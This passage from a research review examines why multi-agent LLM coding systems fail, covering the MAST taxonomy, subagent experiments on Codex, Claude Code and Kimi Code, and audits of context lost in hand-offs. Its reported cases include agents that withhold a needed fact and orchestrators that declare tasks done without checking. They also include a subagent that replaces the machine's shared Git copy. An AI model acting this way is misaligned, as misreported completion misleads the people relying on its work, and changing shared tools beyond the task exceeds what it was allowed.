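| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason and loses its progress | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent meets unclear or missing information and guesses | 11.7% | 6.8% |
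| Inter-agent misalignment | Task derailment | Agents drift away from the objective | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Information withholding | An agent has a fact that another needs and doesn't pass it on | 1.7% | 0.85% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignored other agent's input | An agent receives information or advice and doesn't use it | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes another | 14.0% | 13.2% |
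| Task verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is finished | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| Task verification | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check leaves things out | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| Task verification | Incorrect verification | Somebody checks the result and wrongly accepts it | 6.7% | 9.1% |

These percentages are shares of all labels, not of runs, since each column adds up to about 100%. A run can have several labels, and one ChatDev run in the dataset has at least nine of the 14. If the average run had three labels, for instance, information withholding, with 0.85% of the labels, would occur in about 2.6% of runs.

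The two most common problems in Magentic-One, repeating actions and not checking results, are also prominent here. This overlap gives some support to both studies, but the evidence is not fully independent because OpenAI models did the labelling in both and many of the agents ran on GPT-4o.

Cemri and colleagues deliberately excluded problems that only waste time or money from their list of failure modes. In one AppWorld run, an agent could have fetched the first ten songs of a playlist with a single request, but it and the orchestrator went through ten rounds of conversation, fetching one song each time. This is poor delegation, but the run gets no label for its inefficiency.

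### The Phone Agent's missing sentence

Cemri and colleagues illustrate information withholding with another AppWorld run. The supervisor tells the Phone Agent to log in to a phone app and gives it a password and an email address as the username. The Phone Agent reads in the app's documentation that the username is the account's phone number, but it still tries the email address, and the login fails. It tells the supervisor that the credentials are incorrect and asks for the right ones, without mentioning that the username must be a phone number. The supervisor doesn't ask what went wrong, further login attempts fail, and the task is not completed.

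This is a hand-off loss because the Phone Agent had the reason for the failed login but left it out of its return report. One more sentence would have made clear what the supervisor needed to send. Without it, the request seems to be about a mistyped password.

The run also fits more than one label. Cemri and colleagues count it as information withholding, but they point out that the supervisor failed to seek clarification, which is a separate failure mode. The Phone Agent also didn't follow the documentation it had read, so a labeller could reasonably add reasoning-action mismatch. One missing sentence could then add three labels to the totals, only one of them under withheld information.

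A single agent might have made the same initial mistake, since the Phone Agent tried the email address even though the documentation was in the same context. After the rejection, though, a single agent would still have had the documentation, along with any information the supervisor had about the user's phone number. It would probably have had a better chance of recovering, but nobody ran that comparison.

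### How many labels concern hand-offs

Only information withholding fits the definition of hand-off loss exactly, and it accounts for 0.85% of the labels in the final version. With ignored input, the receiver got the information but didn't use it. These are the only two modes that by definition require a second agent, and together they account for 2.75% of the labels.

A looser count would include any loss of context between steps or agents. Adding loss of conversation history (2.8%) and conversation reset (2.2%) brings the total to about 7.8%. Adding failure to ask for clarification (6.8%) brings it to about 14.6%, on the reasoning that an agent with a vague brief should have asked about it. Including that last category may overcount hand-off failures, because the information may have been missing from the user's original request.

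Even the loosest count is less than half of the often-quoted 36.9% for "inter-agent misalignment", which comes from the April version. The category fell to about 32% in the October version, mainly because failure to ask for clarification dropped from 11.7% to 6.8%. Its name is also misleading, because an agent working alone can drift from its objective or show the category's largest mode, reasoning-action mismatch, in which it reasons its way to one action and takes another.

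The count could still be too low, because hand-off failures can be recorded under other labels. The example that Cemri and colleagues give for reasoning-action mismatch is itself a hand-off failure. If many of the 13.2% with that label are similar, the true share is well above 14.6%. Step repetition may also include hand-off failures, since the label is the same whether an agent redoes a step because it's stuck or because nobody told it that another agent had already finished. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. They write that when an agent lacks information, the cause could be withholding, ignored input, badly managed context or a context that is too long.

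None of the 14 modes in MAST describes an integration failure. A labeller could mark the library program's untested result as incomplete verification and the fine for the 80-year-old as a broken task specification, but no mode covers the mismatched date formats. The low share of hand-off labels is therefore not evidence that integration failures are rare.

Only Magentic-One, HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus have something like an orchestrator that assigns work to other agents during the run, and they supply 285 of the 1,642 traces (about 17%). The rest come from ChatDev and MetaGPT, which follow fixed workflows, and from AG2, whose mathematics runs are closer to a conversation than to delegation.

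The systems also fail in different ways. In the April version, AppWorld often stopped too early, OpenManus repeated steps, and HyperAgent both repeated steps and accepted wrong results. The overall shares therefore depend on how many runs each system contributed, and they could be quite different in a dataset made up mostly of dynamic orchestrators. The differences between systems don't show which design is better, because the systems were doing different tasks.

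This also makes it hard to interpret the changes between versions. An early workshop paper, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 failure modes in four categories. The number of traces then grew from about 200 in April to over 1,000 in an intermediate abstract of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and over 1,600 in the published abstract. A diagram in the April paper has an older set of percentages, with inter-agent misalignment at 31.4%. That category's share went from 31% to 37% and back to 32% within a year, but the researchers were changing which runs they counted, so the systems may not have got any better or worse.

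### Whether design matters more than the model

Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from how people design the systems, and they conjecture that better models alone won't fix them. If they're right, hand-off failures should persist as models improve, unless developers also change how agents divide and check their work.

They start from an analogy with human organizations, which can fail catastrophically even when the people in them are capable. A badly structured organization can leave a skilled employee without the information needed to do the job, and the Phone Agent's supervisor similarly lacked information it needed. The analogy makes it plausible that structure is to blame for failures in these systems, but it can't show how often.

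ChatDev got only a third of its programming tasks right, although they were familiar ones, such as Tic-Tac-Toe, chess and Sudoku, with plenty of examples online. Cemri and colleagues read the traces and found that its code-review agents mostly checked whether the code compiled or had missing comments. One chess program passed every review but still accepted illegal moves. A design that doesn't require any agent to play the game before release is flawed, whichever model it uses. However, a stronger model might play the game without being told to, and the same design would then do much better.

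In another case, Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a standard version of Wordle, a game in which players guess a new five-letter word each day. The program it wrote used a small, fixed list of words. They then explicitly asked for a program with no fixed word bank that picked a new word at random each day. ChatDev produced another fixed list, along with some new errors. Cemri and colleagues conclude that the fault is in how the system interprets specifications, but GPT-4o may equally have been bad at following this instruction. Giving GPT-4o the same request on its own would help separate the two explanations, since a correct program would suggest that the fault is in ChatDev's design.

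Cemri and colleagues write that an agent might disobey the task because the design is flawed, the user's request is poor, the model doesn't understand the instruction, or the model understands it but doesn't comply. All four cases get the same label, which MAST places under system design. That category, originally called "specification issues", contains 44.2% of the labels in the final version. The figure depends on the decision to put five symptoms in this category, so it doesn't show that design causes 44% of failures.

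Their most direct evidence is that changing a system's design helps even when the model stays the same. Adding a check against the task's overall goals raised ChatDev's success rate by 15.6 percentage points, and a later tutorial by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) reports a 53% improvement from redesigning another system. These results show that design matters, but not that it matters more than the model, because the model never changed. Some of ChatDev's gain may also come from the extra computing the check uses.

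Researchers would have to vary both the model and the architecture to compare their effects. An appendix to the final version does compare models with architectures, but the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers choose. Two similar models may well differ less than two frameworks do, and replacing either model with a much weaker one could reverse the result.

The dataset includes one such weak model, CodeLlama-7b, a small open model from 2023. It accounts for 69 of the 70 labels for loss of conversation history in the 400 traces that used open models. So in that part of the data, a failure that MAST classifies under system design came almost entirely from one model. The looser hand-off count above also includes this failure, which means some of the 7.8% reflects the limits of a model that few people would now choose as an agent.

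A more basic difficulty is that a labelled mistake may not have caused the run to fail. Cemri and colleagues found the same labels in runs that succeeded, so an agent can repeat a step or withhold a fact without ruining the result. Finding out which labelled mistakes made a run fail would require correcting one mistake and running the rest again, an experiment that belongs with the work on tracing errors. MAST also has no single-agent baseline for each label, so its figures can't show whether ChatDev repeats steps more often than GPT-4o would alone.

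Cemri and colleagues would probably reply that MAST's main purpose is practical. A developer whose system fails two thirds of the time can label a few hundred runs, see which failure modes are most common, change something, and check whether those modes became rarer. The developer doesn't need to know what a single agent would have done, and the labels can show when a fix for one failure causes another. Cemri and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete, and they accept that better models help. These are fair points, but they support MAST as a debugging tool much better than they support the claim about design and models.

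All the models in the dataset are now out of date. The runs used versions of GPT-4o and Claude, a Qwen2.5 model and CodeLlama, which date from 2023 to early 2025, and current models are far better at long tasks. Stronger models would probably repeat steps or fail to stop less often, and the other modes would then make up a larger share of the labels even if they became no more common. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 traces of newer models diagnosing faults in IT systems. Those tasks consist of long loops of log searches and commands, and most of the 14 modes could appear in them even if one agent did all the work.

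## Commercial coding agents run with and without subagents

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a study of newer systems that includes single-agent runs, which MAST lacks. They ran three commercial coding agents on 354 tasks, once with subagents on and once with them off. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with Kimi K3. The 2,124 runs would cost $20,780 at standard prices.

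Both versions of each product had the same model, prompt, environment and time limit. The tasks came from five benchmarks, listed here from the smallest amount of code to the largest:

- SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks): fix one bug in an existing project, usually by changing a few dozen lines at most.
- RepoZero (150 tasks): rewrite a Python package in JavaScript, or a C interface in Rust.
- NL2Repo (26 tasks): write a Python library from a written description, starting with an empty folder.
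- ProgramBench (50 tasks): rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a working copy that the agent can run but whose code it can't read.
- LoopsBench (28 tasks): carry out a long series of development steps that depend on each other.

### How each product starts subagents and waits for them

Codex's orchestrator gives a subagent one assignment, carries on working, and receives each result as a separate message. Because it doesn't have to plan a whole batch first, it started its first subagent a median of 4% of the way through a run. The average peak was three or fewer subagents at once in every group of tasks. In about a quarter of its runs, Codex started subagents but never had two working at the same time.

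Claude Code's orchestrator writes a script that starts subagents in stages. According to Anthropic, one of the script's commands starts a set of agents together and waits for all of them. The scripts often add review stages with new agents, and in the median run a subagent was still active at the end. On hard LoopsBench tasks, Claude Code started an average of 134 subagents per task.

Kimi Code's orchestrator starts a batch of subagents from a shared template, gives each its own assignment, and waits for the whole batch to finish before doing anything else. On the hard LoopsBench tasks, it started 67 subagents, half as many as Claude Code, but ran more of them at once, with an average peak of 37 compared with Claude Code's 25.

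People may not use the products this way. OpenAI says that current local versions of Codex delegate when the user asks or the project's instructions call for it. Li and colleagues switched on Claude Code's subagents with a setting called ultracode, which makes Claude plan a workflow for every substantive task. Anthropic tells users to turn it off for routine work, so Claude Code's results on short bug fixes come from a setting that Anthropic wouldn't recommend for them.

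### Fewer short tasks solved, more progress on long ones

Each cell shows the result without subagents, then with them. "Solved" is the percentage of tasks on which the agent passed every test, and "tests" is the average percentage of tests passed per task.

| Benchmark | Codex, solved | Codex, tests | Claude Code, solved | Claude Code, tests | Kimi Code, solved | Kimi Code, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
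| SWE-bench Verified | 71.0 → 71.0 | 89.6 → 89.0 | 83.0 → 59.0 | 90.6 → 78.7 | 77.0 → 59.0 | 93.4 → 78.1 |
| RepoZero | 40.0 → 40.7 | 71.2 → 70.9 | 42.7 → 26.7 | 64.9 → 41.5 | 37.3 → 38.7 | 66.7 → 65.5 |
| NL2Repo | 34.6 → 57.7 | 86.2 → 88.8 | 57.7 → 65.4 | 88.4 → 92.2 | 57.7 → 46.2 | 87.9 → 81.3 |
| ProgramBench | 0 → 0 | 53.5 → 58.3 | 0 → 0 | 1.8 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 1.5 → 1.7 |
| LoopsBench | 21.4 → 25.0 | 52.1 → 58.1 | 7.1 → 21.4 | 45.8 → 48.7 | 25.0 → 25.0 | 62.5 → 66.6 |

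Claude Code's fall on SWE-bench Verified is too large to be bad luck. With subagents, it solved five bugs that it had failed to solve alone, but failed to solve 29 that it had solved alone. Its rise on LoopsBench, from 7.1% to 21.4%, is much less certain because it solved only six tasks instead of two. The four tasks whose results changed all went from failed to solved, but if changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

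Across all 354 tasks, Claude Code solved 42 fewer with subagents than without, Kimi Code solved 19 fewer, and Codex solved 8 more. Li and colleagues found the two declines statistically significant, but not Codex's gain.

The effect of subagents improved as the programs got larger. Averaged over the three products, the difference in tests passed was −8.3 percentage points on RepoZero, about zero on NL2Repo, +1.2 on ProgramBench and +4.3 on LoopsBench. The RepoZero figure comes almost entirely from Claude Code, and the ProgramBench gain almost entirely from Codex. Codex's results are better evidence of a trend because they rise at every step, from −0.6 on SWE-bench Verified to −0.3 on RepoZero, +2.6 on NL2Repo, +4.8 on ProgramBench and +6.0 on LoopsBench. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so program size may not be the cause.

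The other two products passed fewer than 2% of the ProgramBench tests with or without subagents. Their runs lasted 39 to 40 minutes on average, and at least one ProgramBench task had a 40-minute limit, so they probably ran out of time either way. Codex took under 25 minutes on average and passed more than half of the tests.

### More tokens and usually more time

Subagents raised total token use for every product, by a factor of 1.41 for Claude Code, about 2.4 for Kimi Code and 3.31 for Codex. Even Codex, which solved slightly more tasks with subagents, went from 7.7 million to 24.1 million tokens per solved task. In *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, Anthropic warns of substantially higher token use and suggests starting with a small task.

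More surprisingly, running agents in parallel didn't save time. The average run took longer with subagents in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. The exception was Kimi Code on ProgramBench, which took about 40 minutes with or without subagents. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi Code took 12.3 minutes with subagents and 11.5 without. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* reports a speed 4.5 times that of a single agent, but that figure is for an upgrade that ran on an earlier model, Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI promotes the feature for large-scale search and batch processing, where the parts are easier to separate.

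In 366 cases, both versions of a product solved the same task. The version with subagents finished first in 102 of these cases, and in 46 it took at least 20% less time.

### What the annotators found in the traces

Two annotators drew up a first list of failure patterns from 50 of the 1,062 runs that had subagents switched on. Three annotators then labelled all 1,062, with two working independently on each run. They compared each run with the same product's run without subagents and could see the test results for both. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77.

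They found 804 failures in 650 runs and none in the other 412. The taxonomy has 28 patterns, grouped into 13 subcategories and four categories.

| Category | Subcategory | What happens | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task orchestration (28.5%) | Missing owner | No agent has the job of doing a required piece of work | 16 (2.0%) |
| Task orchestration | Pseudo-concurrency | Subagents run in parallel, but the work that decides the outcome has to wait | 47 (5.8%) |
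| Task orchestration | Load imbalance | Too many subagents, or too large a job for one of them, leave too little time for essential work | 166 (20.6%) |
| Execution governance (29.0%) | Wrong timing | A subagent starts, finishes or delivers its results at the wrong moment | 166 (20.6%) |
| Execution governance | Failure propagation | A subagent fails, and nobody retries or takes over its work | 42 (5.2%) |
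| Execution governance | No active monitoring | The orchestrator waits when it should act, or doesn't use finished results | 25 (3.1%) |
| Global context (9.3%) | Missing task requirements | A brief leaves out something the subagent needs | 23 (2.9%) |
| Global context | Missing interface contract | Subagents build connected parts without agreeing how they connect | 5 (0.6%) |
| Global context | Overloaded hand-off | Information arrives incomplete, distorted or in too large a quantity | 4 (0.5%) |
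| Global context | Unsupported completion | The orchestrator declares the task done without fully checking the combined result | 18 (2.2%) |
| Global context | Unchanged retry | A replacement subagent repeats earlier work because it inherits none of the progress | 25 (3.1%) |
| Shared state (33.2%) | Concurrent writes | Agents change the same or related files without coordinating | 213 (26.5%) |
| Shared state | Environment contamination | One agent changes a shared folder or tool that another agent is using | 54 (6.7%) |

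Three of the 28 patterns make up half of the instances. In 154 cases, the orchestrator used up the run's budget by starting too many subagents; in 128, a subagent's run ended before its work was finished; and in 120, one agent overwrote a file that was part of the final product. The first two patterns depend heavily on the time limits in the experiment. A user who can leave an agent running all afternoon would probably see them much less often.

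### The seqtk run

In one Kimi Code run on ProgramBench, sensible delegation still failed for lack of time. The task was to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences, within 40 minutes.

The orchestrator spent the first 17.5 minutes testing the original program and writing the code that every command would share: a reader for sequence files, a dispatcher that sends each command to the right function, and a build script. It then divided 22 commands among 20 subagents. In each brief, it named the files to write, described the shared interface, and asked the subagent to compare its results with the original program's. All 20 subagents started within 11 seconds.

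So far, the orchestrator had avoided the mistakes in the library program. Every command had an owner, and the shared interface existed before the subagents started.

The orchestrator then waited for the whole batch. It assumed that a subagent could run for up to two hours, although only 22.5 minutes were left. Two subagents reported back, at 22.3 and 26.7 minutes, but the orchestrator made no more tool calls because the other 18 were still working. When the deadline cut those 18 off, five had already written files for their commands but had not reported that they were done.

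The program compiled, but some commands were missing. The subagent responsible for `seq`, one of the main commands, never wrote its part, so a test that used it got the reply "unrecognized command". The program passed only 92 of 440 tests (21%), but that is far above Kimi Code's average of 1.7% on this benchmark.

If the results had arrived one at a time, as they do in Codex, the orchestrator could have checked the finished commands and spent the last 13 minutes writing some of the missing ones. But orchestrators that don't have to wait can act too soon. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements on ProgramBench, using a custom harness. With minimal instructions, teams scored about six points lower when the orchestrator could keep working while its subagents ran. In the traces the researchers inspected,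 it often acted on partial results or ended the task before the subagents had finished. The gap closed when the instructions included collecting every report first.

### Dropped and duplicated work

Li and colleagues found only 16 instances of a missing owner (the dropped subtask in the library example), but one instance can ruin a whole run. In one NL2Repo task, Kimi Code had to write a Python package called verifiers. It assigned five subagents the parsers and scoring rubrics, the utilities, the documentation, the example environments and a mock client, but left out the core module. One subagent reported that it couldn't test the package end to end because the environment classes were missing. The orchestrator submitted a package that passed none of the tests.

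Kimi Code failed differently when it had to rebuild tailspin, a program that highlights log files. Seventeen subagents investigated different parts of the program's behavior, but none was assigned to write code. The orchestrator was going to write the code itself, but it waited for the subagents' reports before starting. It was still planning when time ran out, and its submission passed 0 of 785 tests. Li and colleagues call this pseudo-concurrency.

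On the same task, Claude Code's orchestrator began building the program without waiting for its subagents, some of which investigated ten areas of behavior while others criticized the findings. The investigations and further rounds of delegation lasted until the deadline, and the program couldn't be built. This counts as load imbalance, which accounts for 39.8% of Claude Code's labels.

Duplicated work has no separate category, so the counts don't measure how common it is. It appears within other failures, such as when a replacement subagent repeats its predecessor's tests, or when the orchestrator and a subagent write the same file.

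### Files that agents overwrite

Concurrent writes are the most common subcategory overall and make up 62.9% of Codex's labels. This is probably because Codex's orchestrator keeps editing while its subagents work in the same folder, whereas Kimi Code's orchestrator has to wait.

In one RepoZero task, Codex had to port part of the Clipper library to Rust. Its orchestrator wrote and built the main file and the modules it used. A subagent then replaced the main file and the project's configuration with versions that arranged the modules differently. The orchestrator detected the change and had to reconcile the two designs before submitting the program. This took extra work, but the final version passed its test.

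Agents can also interfere with each other outside the project's files. While Claude Code was rebuilding the program clog-cli, two subagents used the same temporary folder for their test data, and each deleted and recreated it. The subagent testing Markdown output ended up using the other's JSON data without detecting the mix-up. In another instance, a subagent replaced the computer's shared copy of Git, so later checks that called Git used the modified version.

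An agent that loses its test data this way may look for a bug in correct code, because nothing in its context shows that another agent caused the loss. Giving each agent a separate copy of the files avoids many of these collisions, and Anthropic suggests this for large migrations.

### Lost context, long briefs and repeated attempts

Context problems account for only 9.3% of the instances. Hand-off loss, as defined earlier, accounts for 24 instances (3.0%), made up of 23 cases of missing requirements and one that Li and colleagues call a lossy hand-off. The share is about 6% if it also includes retries in which the second subagent inherits nothing from the first. MAST's closest label, information withholding, had a share of 0.85%, but the tasks and definitions differ too much for a direct comparison.

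In a typical case of a missing requirement, Kimi Code was rebuilding a Python package called icecream. The task required that users be able to import the package's metadata along with everything else. The brief for the subagent responsible for packaging omitted this requirement, and the subagent left the list of exports unchanged.

Too much context can also cause problems. In a RepoZero task based on base58, a text encoding, Claude Code's workflow collected up to 60 findings from each investigation and put them into an 80,000-character brief. That is perhaps 20,000 tokens, which a current model can easily hold in context. Although the brief was missing no facts, the subagent investigated the environment, the source code and the errors again, and its run ended before it had produced the required file.

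Claude Code failed at the Clipper port because its subagents kept repeating the same work. A subagent with a design assignment stalled, and its replacement received the same brief but none of its findings, so it reread the source and repeated the same tests. After four such attempts, time ran out with only the configuration file written. The harness probably contributed to this. According to Anthropic, when an agent produces no output for too long, Claude Code automatically restarts it from the same prompt without the transcript of the earlier attempt, up to five times.

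Li and colleagues found only five cases of a missing interface contract. One caused the mismatch between numeric and text file permissions described earlier, in a Kimi Code run on python-fsutil. The orchestrator had given the subagents separate files but no complete description of the functions they shared. Some of the tests also assumed functions with different parameters. Such mismatches may be undercounted, because they become visible only when somebody runs the parts together, which never happened in the seqtk and tailspin runs.

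### Why the shares don't measure harm

The taxonomy counts each instance once, regardless of its effect on the result. The missing core module in verifiers led to a score of zero. The taxonomy also includes the missing instruction in icecream, although that package passed every test, and a Claude Code run on the hopscotch-map library, in which the orchestrator had a finished program that passed all 39 tests but spent its last minutes waiting for another subagent. In a fourth run, a subagent looking for errors in a port of canonicaljson hit a rate limit and no other agent took over its work, but the program passed 147 of 148 tests.

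Shared-state problems were more frequent than context problems (33.2% against 9.3%) but not necessarily more harmful. Codex's problems were mostly concurrent writes, yet it was the only product that solved more tasks with subagents than without, which suggests that its orchestrator often repaired the damage. Estimating the harm would require comparing the scores of runs with each label to the single agent's scores on the same tasks. Li and colleagues have released the traces and labels, which makes this comparison possible.

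### When subagents helped

Li and colleagues also studied 131 pairs of runs in which subagents had helped. In these pairs, the run with subagents passed more tests, solved a task that the single agent didn't, or finished sooner by at least a minute and at least 20% without passing fewer tests. They describe three situations where subagents helped.

In some runs, subagents did separate parts of the job and the orchestrator successfully combined them. When Kimi Code rebuilt justext, a library that extracts text from web pages, the orchestrator wrote the core algorithm while eight subagents handled supporting files and checks. The job took 468 seconds, compared with 734 for the single agent, and both versions passed every test.

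In other cases, agents tried different solutions and the orchestrator chose between them or combined them. Codex's orchestrator and a subagent each rebuilt a game environment called Halite. The orchestrator combined the subagent's map with its own communication code, and the result passed 292 of 391 tests. The single agent's program didn't compile and passed none. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the single agent, which might also have produced a working program with a second attempt.

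Subagents also helped by checking the orchestrator's assumptions early enough for it to change its approach. In a set of security exercises from LoopsBench, a Codex subagent found a mathematical detail needed for an attack on digital signatures. The orchestrator used this detail to make its solution more general and passed every check, while the single agent failed.

Li and colleagues picked these pairs for their good results, so the three situations show how subagents can help but don't predict when they will. The 17 investigators in the tailspin run were also doing separate, complementary work. In each successful run, though, the orchestrator used the subagents' work in time.

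Samway and colleagues tested more directly which work is worth delegating. On ProgramBench, orchestrators that used subagents only for exploring and planning scored as well as those that used them throughout, at half the cost. Cheaper models were good enough for exploring, but using them to write the code lowered the team's score below that of a single strong agent. On Commit0, a benchmark that supplies the layout of the program, writing code was the most useful job to delegate. This suggests that subagents help most with whichever part of the task is limiting progress. In the tailspin run, the orchestrator also delegated exploration, but had no time left to use the results.

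### Newer models and repeated runs

Li and colleagues chose their agents in July 2026, and all three companies' products keep changing. They also ran each combination only once. They argue that chance is unlikely to have affected the main trends, partly because Codex's results without subagents on LoopsBench were close to those the benchmark's creators had published.

A November study by Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, offers a check on both points. They tested three newer models in Codex, with a four-hour limit per run, and allowed but didn't require the orchestrator to delegate. They also ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 on a smaller set of tasks, once per task in each setup.

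| Product and model | Benchmark | Tests passed, single agent | Tests passed, with subagents | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | NL2Repo (30 tasks) | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | ProgramBench (30 tasks) | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| Codex, GPT-6 Sol | ProgramBench (30 tasks) | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | ProgramBench (30 tasks) | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |
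| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | ProgramBench (10 tasks) | 90.7% | 95.5% | 3.1 times |

The gains from subagents are small, and Codex's single agent did as well or better at equal cost. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from one task, on which it passed 13.0% of the tests as a single agent and 87.7% with subagents. The median gain per task was 1.5 points. On ten NL2Repo tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 90.5% with subagents and 94.4% without them. The drop came from a single task in which the program lacked helper code that the tests needed.

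Claude Code's score of 90.7% without subagents is far above the 1.8% that Li and colleagues measured on the same benchmark. The model is newer and the tasks are a different sample, but much of the difference probably comes from having hours instead of about 40 minutes. This is another reason not to treat the earlier ProgramBench results as conclusive evidence about delegation.

A single comparison can be unreliable. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average. On 10 of the 30 tasks, subagents helped in one repetition and hurt in the other. Much of this variation averages out over 100 or 150 tasks, but it makes individual cases like Halite, and small benchmarks like LoopsBench, much weaker evidence.

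Lyu and colleagues then looked at 16 hard ProgramBench tasks to see where the gains came from. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent tended to stop as soon as its own narrow checks passed. For example, when it rebuilt the database tool skeema, its tests never connected to a database. Subagents raised the average score on the hard tasks by 8.8 points. Instructing the single agent to explore the original program thoroughly before writing code raised it by 6.7 points at a fraction of the cost. The median gain was 4.9 points with subagents but only 1.3 with the instruction, so the instruction helped a lot on a few tasks and little on most.

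With later models, the average gain from subagents on these tasks fell to 6.0 points for GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to newer single agents checking their own work for longer. The decline isn't clear-cut, though, because on the ten of the 16 tasks that were also in the random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points.

Samway and colleagues found clearer benefits with GPT-5.6 models, at three to seven times the cost of a single agent. The gains were largest on easy tasks, the opposite of what Lyu and colleagues found in Codex. The two studies used different harnesses and instructions, so task difficulty alone is a poor guide to when delegation will help.

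To see what happens when no agent can stop early, Lyu and colleagues kept some runs going for up to 20 hours. A single agent on a long run often kept making small edits with little effect. Clearing its context and letting it continue from the existing code led to faster progress in the first hour in all six comparisons, so a fresh context can help even without dividing the work. Subagents still did clearly better at equal cost on one of the three tasks, delta, a program for viewing changes between files. On that task, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent had written all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team had divided its code among 22 files.

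Dividing code into modules can also go wrong. In an extra test, Codex had to build an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The orchestrator wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Some of these libraries worked better than the single agent's versions, but the single agent's program passed more tests overall, including 76 that the team's program failed. Of those 76 tests, 69 needed access to the call stack, the interpreter's record of which functions are running. Two of the libraries depended on that access, but no agent had provided it.

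## Experiments on context lost at the hand-off

Researchers can pick one fact in advance and check which agents had it. This is more mechanical than labelling a trace, where annotators have to judge whether a missing fact mattered and where it went missing. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) ran such a check in *AppSci-Bench*, using the name of a data field.

### A field name followed through 292 builds

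In their benchmark, models have to build AI agents for businesses, such as one that finds policy violations in documents meant for customers. An orchestrator interviews a simulated business user, looks at the company's data and delegates the coding to a subagent. Each brief to the subagent consists of a task and some context, both in free text. The subagent can also read any files already in the shared workspace.

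The finished program receives documents as attachments. The orchestrator's own instructions specify that each attachment has the fields `file_type`, `file_name` and `file_data`, and that `file_data` holds the encoded document. A program that looks for the document under another field name won't find it. The orchestrator's guidance on delegating is vaguer than Anthropic's advice on briefs, because it calls for "relevant context" but doesn't mention copying field names exactly.

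A wrong field name in the code can have three causes:

- Elicitation gap: the orchestrator never obtained the field name.
- Hand-off loss: the orchestrator had the field name but left it out of every brief.
- Implementation error: the orchestrator passed the field name on, and the subagent still got the code wrong.

Srivastava and colleagues audited all 292 builds that had produced code, from seven models. On the three tasks with attachments, a build failed if its code never mentioned `file_data`. On the three tasks with a strict response format, it failed if the benchmark rejected at least half of its responses for breaking that format. They then attributed each failure to one of the causes by searching for the exact field names in what the orchestrator had received and what it had written to its subagents.

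In one document-review build, an orchestrator running on Claude Opus 4.8 told the subagent that the input might include files and that "The document text is whatever is in the input". The subagent had to guess where the text would be, and wrote code that looked under `content`, `data` and `b64`. The finished program never read the document it was supposed to review. It still scored 0.37 out of 1, so the problem wasn't obvious from the score. Another build of the same task, whose brief included an instruction to decode the "file data", scored 0.50.

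Hand-off loss occurred in 29 of the 292 builds (9.9%) and caused 29 of the 54 format failures (53.7%). All 29 concerned attachments, so the rate on the three tasks with attachments was 23.0%. The other 25 format failures concerned response fields, and came from elicitation gaps (19) and implementation errors (6). This split makes sense because the orchestrator had the attachment format from the start but had to get the response fields from a user who gave details only when asked.

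The rate also varied greatly between tasks. The 42 document review builds accounted for 24 of the 29 losses. A task about recorded customer calls also used attachments, but its description mentioned decoding `file_data`, and only one of its 42 builds lost the name. An orchestrator is probably much more likely to pass on a fact that appears next to the task it belongs to.

Document-review builds that lost the name averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the rest. Weaker models lost it more often and would probably have scored lower anyway, so the missing name doesn't account for the whole difference.

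| Model | Lost the field name with split work | Failed to read attachments in its maker's own harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 18 | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 18 | not run |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 18 | not run |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 of 18 | not run |

The last column is the single-agent baseline. In Claude Code and Codex, the agent that read the format also wrote the code, and no build failed to read its attachments. The comparison is imperfect because those agents also had the format in a file, which the subagents in the split harness lacked. Splitting the work made it possible to lose the name, though even the weakest model kept it in most of its builds. Eighteen builds are too few to show that a model never loses the name. A model that lost it 15% of the time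 would still keep it in all eighteen about one time in twenty.

The 9.9% is a lower bound on hand-off loss. If the orchestrator mentioned the field name only after the subagent had written the code, the audit counted the failure as an implementation error. The audit also covers only facts that a script can find by searching for a word, so it wouldn't detect that an orchestrator had left out a business rule, one of the user's answers or a condition for testing.

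### Why Opus 5 still scored lower

Opus 5 never lost the field name, yet it scored 44.7% in the split harness and 59.1% in Claude Code when its instructions included testing and improving its own work. The score uses the worst of three builds on each test case, so one bad build lowers it a lot. Srivastava and colleagues think the rest of the gap probably comes from other context that the orchestrator didn't pass on, and from programs that worked but were lower quality. Claude Code also used twice as many tokens in these runs, and its tools may suit the model better.

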